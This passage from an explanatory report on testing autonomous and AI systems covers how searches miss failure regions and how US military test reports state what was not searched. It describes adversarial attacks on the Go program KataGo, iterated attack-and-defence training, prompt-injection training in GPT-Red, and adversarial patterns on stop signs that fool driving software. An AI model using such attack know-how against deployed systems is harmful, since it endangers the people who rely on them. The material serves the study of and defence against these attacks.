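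KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. They trained new attackers against these programs. The first row of the table is the earlier result that Wang and colleagues obtained against the May 2023 version, and the other rows come from the later study:

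| Defence | New attack | KataGo's positions per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rings, May 2023 | Altered ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on rings, December 2023 | Altered ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on rings, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on rings and gifts, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
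| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different network design | Ring around small groups | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but none removed the weakness. Against the program that had been through nine rounds, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

The nine rounds show that a search can fail even when the defender is still vulnerable. In each round, the defender trained against the latest attacker, and a new attacker then trained against the improved defender. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight had little success, which made their opponents look robust. But the ninth attacker beat all of those defenders, even when they searched many moves ahead. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. The final defender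 beat all eight earlier attackers, so a tester who only repeated known attacks would have declared it repaired.

It is unclear how many failure regions these attacks represent. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer argues that the attacks on the long ring and on the different network design are still cyclic attacks, and that the particular variant may not matter much. A human who understands one ring can handle the others, but the trained networks did not generalise this way, so for repair each variant behaved like a separate failure region. The gift attack exploits a different weakness, because it relies on a rule against repeating positions.

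These results are for networks from 2022 to 2024, so they don't show how vulnerable current Go programs are. More recent work on language models is more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained attackers and defenders together on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. The defenders' robustness on held-out tests rose almost steadily, and training attackers against several defenders made the attacks more diverse. However, held-out tests are easier to pass than attacks from a new attacker trained against the finished defender, which exposed the weakness in Go.

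### Expected loss and an adversary's maximum

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that an ordinary encounter falls in failure region *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be the loss if it does. The expected loss per ordinary encounter is

Σ *p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ.

An adversary doesn't draw encounters at random. If *q*ᵢ is the chance that a deliberate attempt to trigger region *i* succeeds, an adversary who knows all the regions can cause an expected loss of

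max *q*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

over the regions it can reach. When a share *a* of encounters involves such an adversary, the total is

(1 − *a*) Σ *p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ + *a* max *q*ᵢ*c*ᵢ.

Suppose a system has a large failure region that it enters once in 1,000 ordinary encounters and a small pocket of failures that it enters once in a billion. In a million ordinary encounters, the large region causes about 1,000 failures and the pocket causes 0.001. If an adversary then takes part in 1% of the encounters and triggers the pocket in 90% of those, the pocket causes 9,000 failures. It would still cause more failures than the large region if the adversary took part in only one encounter in 800.

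The maximum also changes the value of repairs. If an adversary can trigger failures in one region with 90% success and in another with 80%, and both cause the same loss, repairing the first reduces the adversary's success only to 80%. *Position* (2025), a paper on defences for machine-learning models, likewise says that an attacker needs only one undefended route. Without an adversary, every repair removes its own share of the expected loss, so an incomplete search is still very useful. High region recall therefore matters far more when an adversary is looking for the regions that the tester missed.

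An adversary's chance of hitting a missed failure region depends on which variables they can control or wait for. The haze pocket in the pedestrian example covers a tenth of each variable's range, so uniformly random encounters hit it once in 1,000 times. Someone who can choose when a decoy steps into the road controls the distance, which raises the chance to 1 in 100. If they can also wait for a day with the right visibility, the chance rises to 1 in 10.

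### What it costs to find and trigger a pocket

Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, propose judging a protection by how hard it is for an adversary to defeat. They argue that "once effective disturbances are discovered, they cannot be considered rare corner cases".

In the example, an adversary prints a pattern on a stop sign so that a car's camera software doesn't recognise the sign. The adversary can vary the strength of the pattern, the height of the sign and three angles. The protection compares the results of two recognition programs with a map of where stop signs should be, and alerts the driver if they disagree suspiciously. An attack scores lower if people would notice the altered sign, because being noticed is one of the drawbacks for the adversary.

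For some altered signs, this protection scored about the same as a dummy that never raises an alert. A fixed test set of those signs would have shown no difference between the two. Molina-Markham and colleagues therefore searched for signs that would defeat the protection. After 100 initial simulations, a surrogate-based search ran another 150 without finding one. The simulations took about an hour each, or more than ten days in total. In a check with a real car and three printed signs, the scores were in the same order as in simulation.

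The failed search is weak evidence that the protection is secure. Even if the 150 runs had been independent and uniform, a region would have had to fill at least 2% of the space for them to have a 95% chance of hitting it. With five variables, a region that size spans almost half of each range. The result also applies only to an adversary who searches in a similar way, and in Go, several searches failed before another succeeded.

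An adversary can run the search once and use the result many times. Training the cyclic attack took 2,223 days on one graphics processor, which is about three minutes per game when spread over a million games. The human player didn't have to run the search at all, because he could study the finished attack. Without further training, the attacking program also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong Go programs, so an attack developed on one system can sometimes work on another.

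### Which ranking suits military systems?

There is a good case for ranking failures by likelihood even in military testing. A naval test range can run only a few trials. An underwater vehicle has to deal with tides and navigation errors on every mission but may never face an enemy who knows its software. The attackers in Go could query a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, whereas an enemy may have no copy of a military system. A worst-case ranking that includes every conceivable action can also be useless for setting priorities, because every complex system fails under some conditions. Searching for attacks also takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round experiment, the attack training used 18 times as much as the defence training.

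The case for the adversary's ranking is that an enemy also searches for failures, and does not need to find every region. It may capture a vehicle, build a similar one or watch the system in use. If all vehicles run the same software, a failure found in one may be exploitable across the whole fleet. Once the enemy knows which situations cause failures, it can create them, so frequencies recorded before the conflict become a poor guide to how often those situations will occur. A tester who ignores improbable situations may therefore leave untested the ones the enemy will create.

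A tester doesn't have to choose one ranking for all variables. Let *e* stand for the variables that an enemy controls, such as the path of a decoy, and *n* for natural ones, such as the current. The tester can look for

max over *e* of the average loss over *n*,

weighting the natural variables by their probabilities. If the enemy can observe the conditions and wait for favourable ones, those variables belong with *e*. This keeps improbable accidents from using up the budget without assuming that an enemy will behave like ordinary traffic. Its weakness is that the tester has to judge what the enemy can control, and an error there can exclude the pocket that matters most.

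### Failures that are both likely and diverse

The method in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, which uses a cheap substitute to choose tests for an expensive target system, looks for failures that are both likely and diverse. "Likely" here means likely to fail, not likely to occur in use. Each round has three steps:

1. Select candidate scenarios that are far from those already tested or that lie between known groups.
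2. Predict how badly the target will perform in each, using a surrogate model of the target and results from the substitute. The less closely the two agree nearby, the less weight the substitute gets. Keep only the candidates with a high predicted risk.
3. Sort these into groups and test one scenario from each on the target.

Some of the gains were much smaller than the headline figure of up to twice as many failures as the baselines. In a driving task, 32% of the new method's tests were failures, compared with 21% to 23% for random sampling. In tests of a real four-legged robot, the share was 60%, compared with 50% for a competing method. The gap was more important at the highest severity level, where the new method's share was 20% and the competing method found no failures.

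An experiment with recorded street scenes shows the price of diversity. The researchers removed parts of the method and measured the share of tests that failed and the average distance between the failures:

| Version | Tests that failed | Severe failures | Spread of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Without the diversity steps | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Diversity only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |

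The full method found a quarter fewer failures, but they were spread much more widely, which is probably worthwhile for a tester worried about lock-in. As with other distance-based scores, though, a wide spread does not prove that region recall is high. The method found both failure regions in an artificial two-variable problem within 40 tests, but two regions are too few to show whether its recall is generally high.

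A tester who wants to rank failures by expected loss would have to weight the candidates by their probability in use. A tester preparing for an enemy would instead limit the candidates to situations the enemy can create. Neither change would help find a pocket of failures that the substitute doesn't reproduce. As in *SimFusion*, the search would probably filter out that pocket as safe unless an earlier test on the target had landed near it. An enemy experimenting on the real vehicle could still find it, because those experiments don't go through the filter.

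## How military test reports state what was not searched

A commander who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission depends on the test report to know which situations the testers searched. If the report leaves out the conditions the testers held fixed, the commander can't tell an untested situation from a safe one. US rules require testers to report test conditions and limitations, but the Pentagon's manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems sets no standard for how complete a search must be.

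### What testers must report

Operational testing checks whether a system works for military users under realistic conditions. For AI-enabled and autonomous systems, testers follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual comes closest to requiring completeness where it directs testers to define the operational space and "develop the rationale for system performance across the full space". Testers could base that rationale on random runs, a smooth surrogate model or a Lipschitz constant. The manual doesn't set a number of runs, a confidence level or a size above which testers must find every failure region.

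Testers must define their own criteria for an adequate test. The manual gives two examples. One measures how much the test data differ from the training data, and the other measures whether combinations of features in the operational environment also occur in the test data. Both are coverage metrics and have the same weakness as those for driving scenarios.

The manual's definition of combinatorial testing could encourage a stronger claim. It says the technique tests "all possible interactions" of a system's inputs, which allows "pseudo-exhaustive testing". A commander who read that a set of tests was pseudo-exhaustive would probably expect it to cover more than pairs of values, but the 30 tests in the earlier example cover only pairs.

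The manual also excludes generative AI and *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, until test procedures for them mature. KataGo learned to play Go by reinforcement learning, so the manual wouldn't apply to a military system trained the same way.

The manual refers testers to more general rules, including the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), for what to put in reports. This instruction requires reports to include "test conditions" and "test limitations", and allows them to list areas for further investigation. A tester would probably mention that a simulation contained no other vessels, but it is less clear that they would have to mention that an adaptive search placed most of its runs along one boundary.

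Under the instruction, a test is not complete if testers have lost or never gathered required data and nobody has waived the requirement. "Complete" here means that the testers have carried out the approved plan. This adds a fourth meaning to the three that Zhang and colleagues distinguished, and a test that is complete in this sense can still miss any number of failure regions.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees this kind of testing across the Pentagon, is best placed to demand a clear account of what a search may have missed, even though the rules don't spell one out. For systems on an oversight list, the director's staff analyse the data independently and judge whether the testing was adequate. A major program can't go beyond low-rate production until the director has reported to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

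Autonomous weapons also come under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in 2023. According to Military Times, it requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders can hardly judge whether to use a weapon in a situation without knowing whether it has been tested there, though the quoted clause doesn't specify how thoroughly testers must search.

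### Advice that can lead to lock-in

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. These components have very many parameters, and their outputs are hard to predict and can change when the input changes slightly. This makes it harder to generalise from the tests already run.

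The guidebook doesn't focus on systems whose only AI is hand-written rules, because it treats them as ordinary software. In the tide example, a rule of this kind made the underwater vehicle turn back when fuel ran low, and that was enough to create the failure window, so testers need to report unexplored space for such software too.

A second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), deals with search directly, though it is advice and "not a directive". It defines coverage as "the spectrum of input conditions under which the system is understood". That is a better goal than counting the conditions tested at least once, but the definition gives no standard for when testers understand a condition well enough.

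The guidebook says that weather, terrain, traffic, threats and teammates could easily combine into billions to trillions of possible situations, and suggests that fast simulation can examine trillions of scenarios. Completing one trillion in a year would take about 32,000 runs per second.

The guidebook advises testers to reduce the work by starting with large batches of simulations and using the results to "cull the state space". Later, more realistic and expensive tests should concentrate on conditions where the outcome is uncertain. But if the first batch missed the haze pocket in the pedestrian example, testers would cull the conditions around it as easy passes, and every later test would miss it too.

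The guidebook also recommends automated boundary search and names RAPT as one of three examples. It says testers can efficiently characterise the safe regions "within the full operating environment". The drawbacks it lists are the need for representative simulations and the effort of connecting them to statistical tools. It doesn't mention that the search can miss a boundary, as RAPT did before the Keyport trials.

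The omission is odd because the guidebook's next section, on tracing the sequences of events that lead to a failure, warns that testers may miss potential failure points. The section on boundary search should include the same warning. Without it, a tester could follow the advice correctly and still report everything outside the mapped boundaries as safe.

### Conditions that the simulation holds fixed

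The US rule closest to a statement of fixed variables is in the Department of Defense's simulation manual, *DoDM 5000.102* (2024). Before testers can use simulation results as evidence in an operational test, the test agency must *accredit* the simulation, which means certifying that its results are acceptable for their intended use. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can waive this requirement. Accreditation depends on a comparison with live data and covers only the part of the operating conditions for which the simulation is intended.

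The plan for that comparison must list the conditions that testers will vary. It must also describe "any conditions that will not be varied", and any missing parameters, if they may significantly influence the results. It must state how much of the simulated range the live data will cover. A commander would learn a great deal if the final report also included this information.

However, the rule is about whether the simulation matches reality, not whether a search has explored the simulation. A simulator could reproduce the haze pocket perfectly even if no run had reached it.

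The words "significantly influence" also allow the error described in the section on screening. A tester relying on a low sensitivity index could hold the street lighting fixed and leave it out of the plan. It would be safer to list every variable held fixed, however small its measured influence.

The plan must also name the test points that the simulation will run. The tester can easily list these for a grid, and can fix them in advance for random runs by recording the seed. An adaptive search chooses its points during the test, so its plan can list only the first batch and the rule for choosing the rest. The final report should then include the algorithm, its settings and the points it ran, so that readers can see where the search concentrated.

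### The state of oversight in 2026

The people who would have to check such reports were short of resources even before the staff cuts of 2025. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that January that the Pentagon's senior weapons testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major systems against AI and other new technologies. In the annual report, the director expected the new testing manuals to help, but also called for more resources.

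In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results. The GAO surveyed one official from each project:

- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
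- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding.

One purpose of testing is to find risks, so it isn't necessarily bad that six teams had identified some. The other four may have safer systems or may not have looked as hard, and readers can't tell which from the count. A search that finds no failures is ambiguous in the same way.

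The answers about monitoring matter more for missed failure regions, because missions after fielding will include conditions missing from the simulation. Some projects were still in early stages and may get a monitoring plan later. Ten projects out of more than 300 are also too few to show how common the problem is.

The Pentagon has few staff for this work. Its responsible AI division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address the understaffing and clarify the duties of the office that oversees AI rules, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

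Policy may also change. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 was not designed for. Military Times reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing new capabilities, the threat from adversaries and lessons from fighting Iran. The hearing also covered a request to raise the annual budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion.

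Michael's office published both developmental-testing guidebooks, so it could easily add advice on reporting missed regions. Existing rules already require testers to report limitations, so they don't have to wait for that advice.

### A statement for an underwater vehicle

Suppose a laboratory tests an imaginary underwater vehicle much like the one that Mullins simulated. An adaptive search runs 40,000 missions and finds four failure regions. The testers draw an outline around each region. They then run another 10,000 missions, which they choose uniformly at random, and 212 of these fail, all inside the outlines. Their report could include this statement:

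| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Control software, version 4.2 |
| What counts as failure | The vehicle hits an obstacle, enters the no-go area or doesn't return |
| Variables searched | Current (0–1.5 m/s), fuel at launch (60–100%), navigation error (0–50 m), transmission window (10–60 minutes), two coordinates of one obstacle (anywhere in a 3 km square) |
| Conditions held fixed | No other vessels, no jamming, calm surface, one type of seabed |
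| Search | 40,000 runs of a boundary search, with its settings in an annex, then 10,000 uniform runs (20% of the total) |
| Known failures | Four regions, with outlines that the testers drew before the uniform runs |
| Runs without a result | None |
| Assumptions | The uniform runs are independent, and the test oracle recognises every failure |
| Simulator limits | Live trials support the model only for currents up to 1 m/s |
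| Conclusion | With 95% confidence, simulated failures outside the four outlines fill at most 0.03% of the searched space. Nothing follows about the conditions held fixed. |

The limit comes from the 3/*v* rule, since 3/10,000 is 0.03%, and it applies to all the undiscovered failures together.

The report needs to state what share of the runs were uniform. If it gave only the total of 50,000, a reader might apply the rule to all of them and get a limit of 0.006%, which is one-fifth of the correct value.

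The order of the steps also matters, because testers who drew the outlines after seeing the uniform runs could put every failure inside a "known" region and never report an unexpected one. With the outlines fixed in advance, one failure outside them would raise the limit to 0.047%, and five would raise it to 0.105%. The statement doesn't rule out a second fault inside an outline, like the hidden defect in the surgical-robot study.

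Runs that crash the simulator can weaken the conclusion far more than a few failures would. If 40 of the 10,000 runs ended without a result, the testers would have to allow for all 40 being new failures, which would put the limit at about 0.52%. This is a realistic concern because nearly a fifth of the scenarios that Mullins generated for Keyport didn't run to completion. A report should give the number of unfinished runs and show whether they cluster in one part of the space.

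Live trials support the simulator's model for only two thirds of the range of currents, and about 6,700 of the uniform runs fall within that part of the range. For the real vehicle, the testers can therefore claim only that undiscovered failures fill no more than about 0.045% of that part of the test space, and only if the simulator is accurate throughout it.

More runs would tighten these limits but would provide no evidence about other vessels, jamming or rough water. The version number matters because fixing any of the four regions changes the software, and testers then need new uniform runs to make the same claim about the repaired version. The guidebook on autonomous systems similarly says that test results are only a snapshot of a system that keeps learning after deployment.

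### Would such statements help an enemy?

An enemy who read this statement would learn that nobody had tested the vehicle near other vessels or under jamming. That would narrow the enemy's own search, so the objection is serious for a published report.

But a report can be useful to a commander without being public. *DoDI 5000.98* already requires testers to follow classification guidance, so they can put sensitive entries in a classified version. The outlines of known failures need the most protection because they show an enemy where the vehicle fails. The 0.03% limit reveals much less because it doesn't show where any remaining failures are.

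Secrecy is also risky, because mission planners who don't see the classified version may use the vehicle in the very conditions an enemy would want. An enemy may also find a failure without any report, as the attackers did in Go.

### Will commanders misread the number?

The guidebook on autonomous systems lists incomplete details of test conditions among the reasons commanders may use a system where it won't work or fail to use it where it would. Adding a percentage such as 0.03% could make these mistakes more likely if commanders took it to be the chance that a mission fails.

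The number measures a share of the searched space. With six variables, a region that fills 0.03% of the space can span about a quarter of each variable's range. Such a region might cover currents above 1.1 m/s and fuel below 70%, with a similar span for the other four variables. A unit that works in those conditions every day could have a failure on every mission.

To reduce the risk of misreading, the testers can put the fixed conditions before the percentage and warn plainly that the percentage isn't a failure rate. They could also name a few missions the statement covers and a few it doesn't. If they know the operational distribution, they can draw a separate set of runs from it and report a limit on the probability of failure per simulated mission. That would be closer to what commanders want to know, though CNAS (2025), a think tank, notes that technical measures of performance may not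 correlate directly with performance in operations.

In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a system that would evaluate AI models and give "easily understood" results in a form that decision makers can act on, according to the journalist Michael Peck. A clear format won't prevent every mistake, but if a report doesn't state what was not searched, readers may make the worse mistake of assuming that the testers found every failure.

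### Does the extra reporting slow fielding?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that the national security risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". By that standard, adding another entry to a test report could be seen as a further delay.

The statement takes little work to write because the testers already had to choose the variables, ranges and algorithm to run the search. At one minute per run, the 10,000 uniform runs take a week on one machine or less than two hours on 100 machines. With a slower simulator, the testers could use fewer runs and report a higher limit.

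The statement could cause a longer delay if an official learns from it that nobody has tested the vehicle near other vessels and refuses to field it until someone has. But the official could instead approve it for areas without other vessels and extend the approval later. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends this kind of step-by-step certification, for some tasks before others. It also recommends onboard monitors that stop a vehicle from taking unsafe actions. Such a monitor could make this vehicle turn back when the current exceeds 1 m/s.
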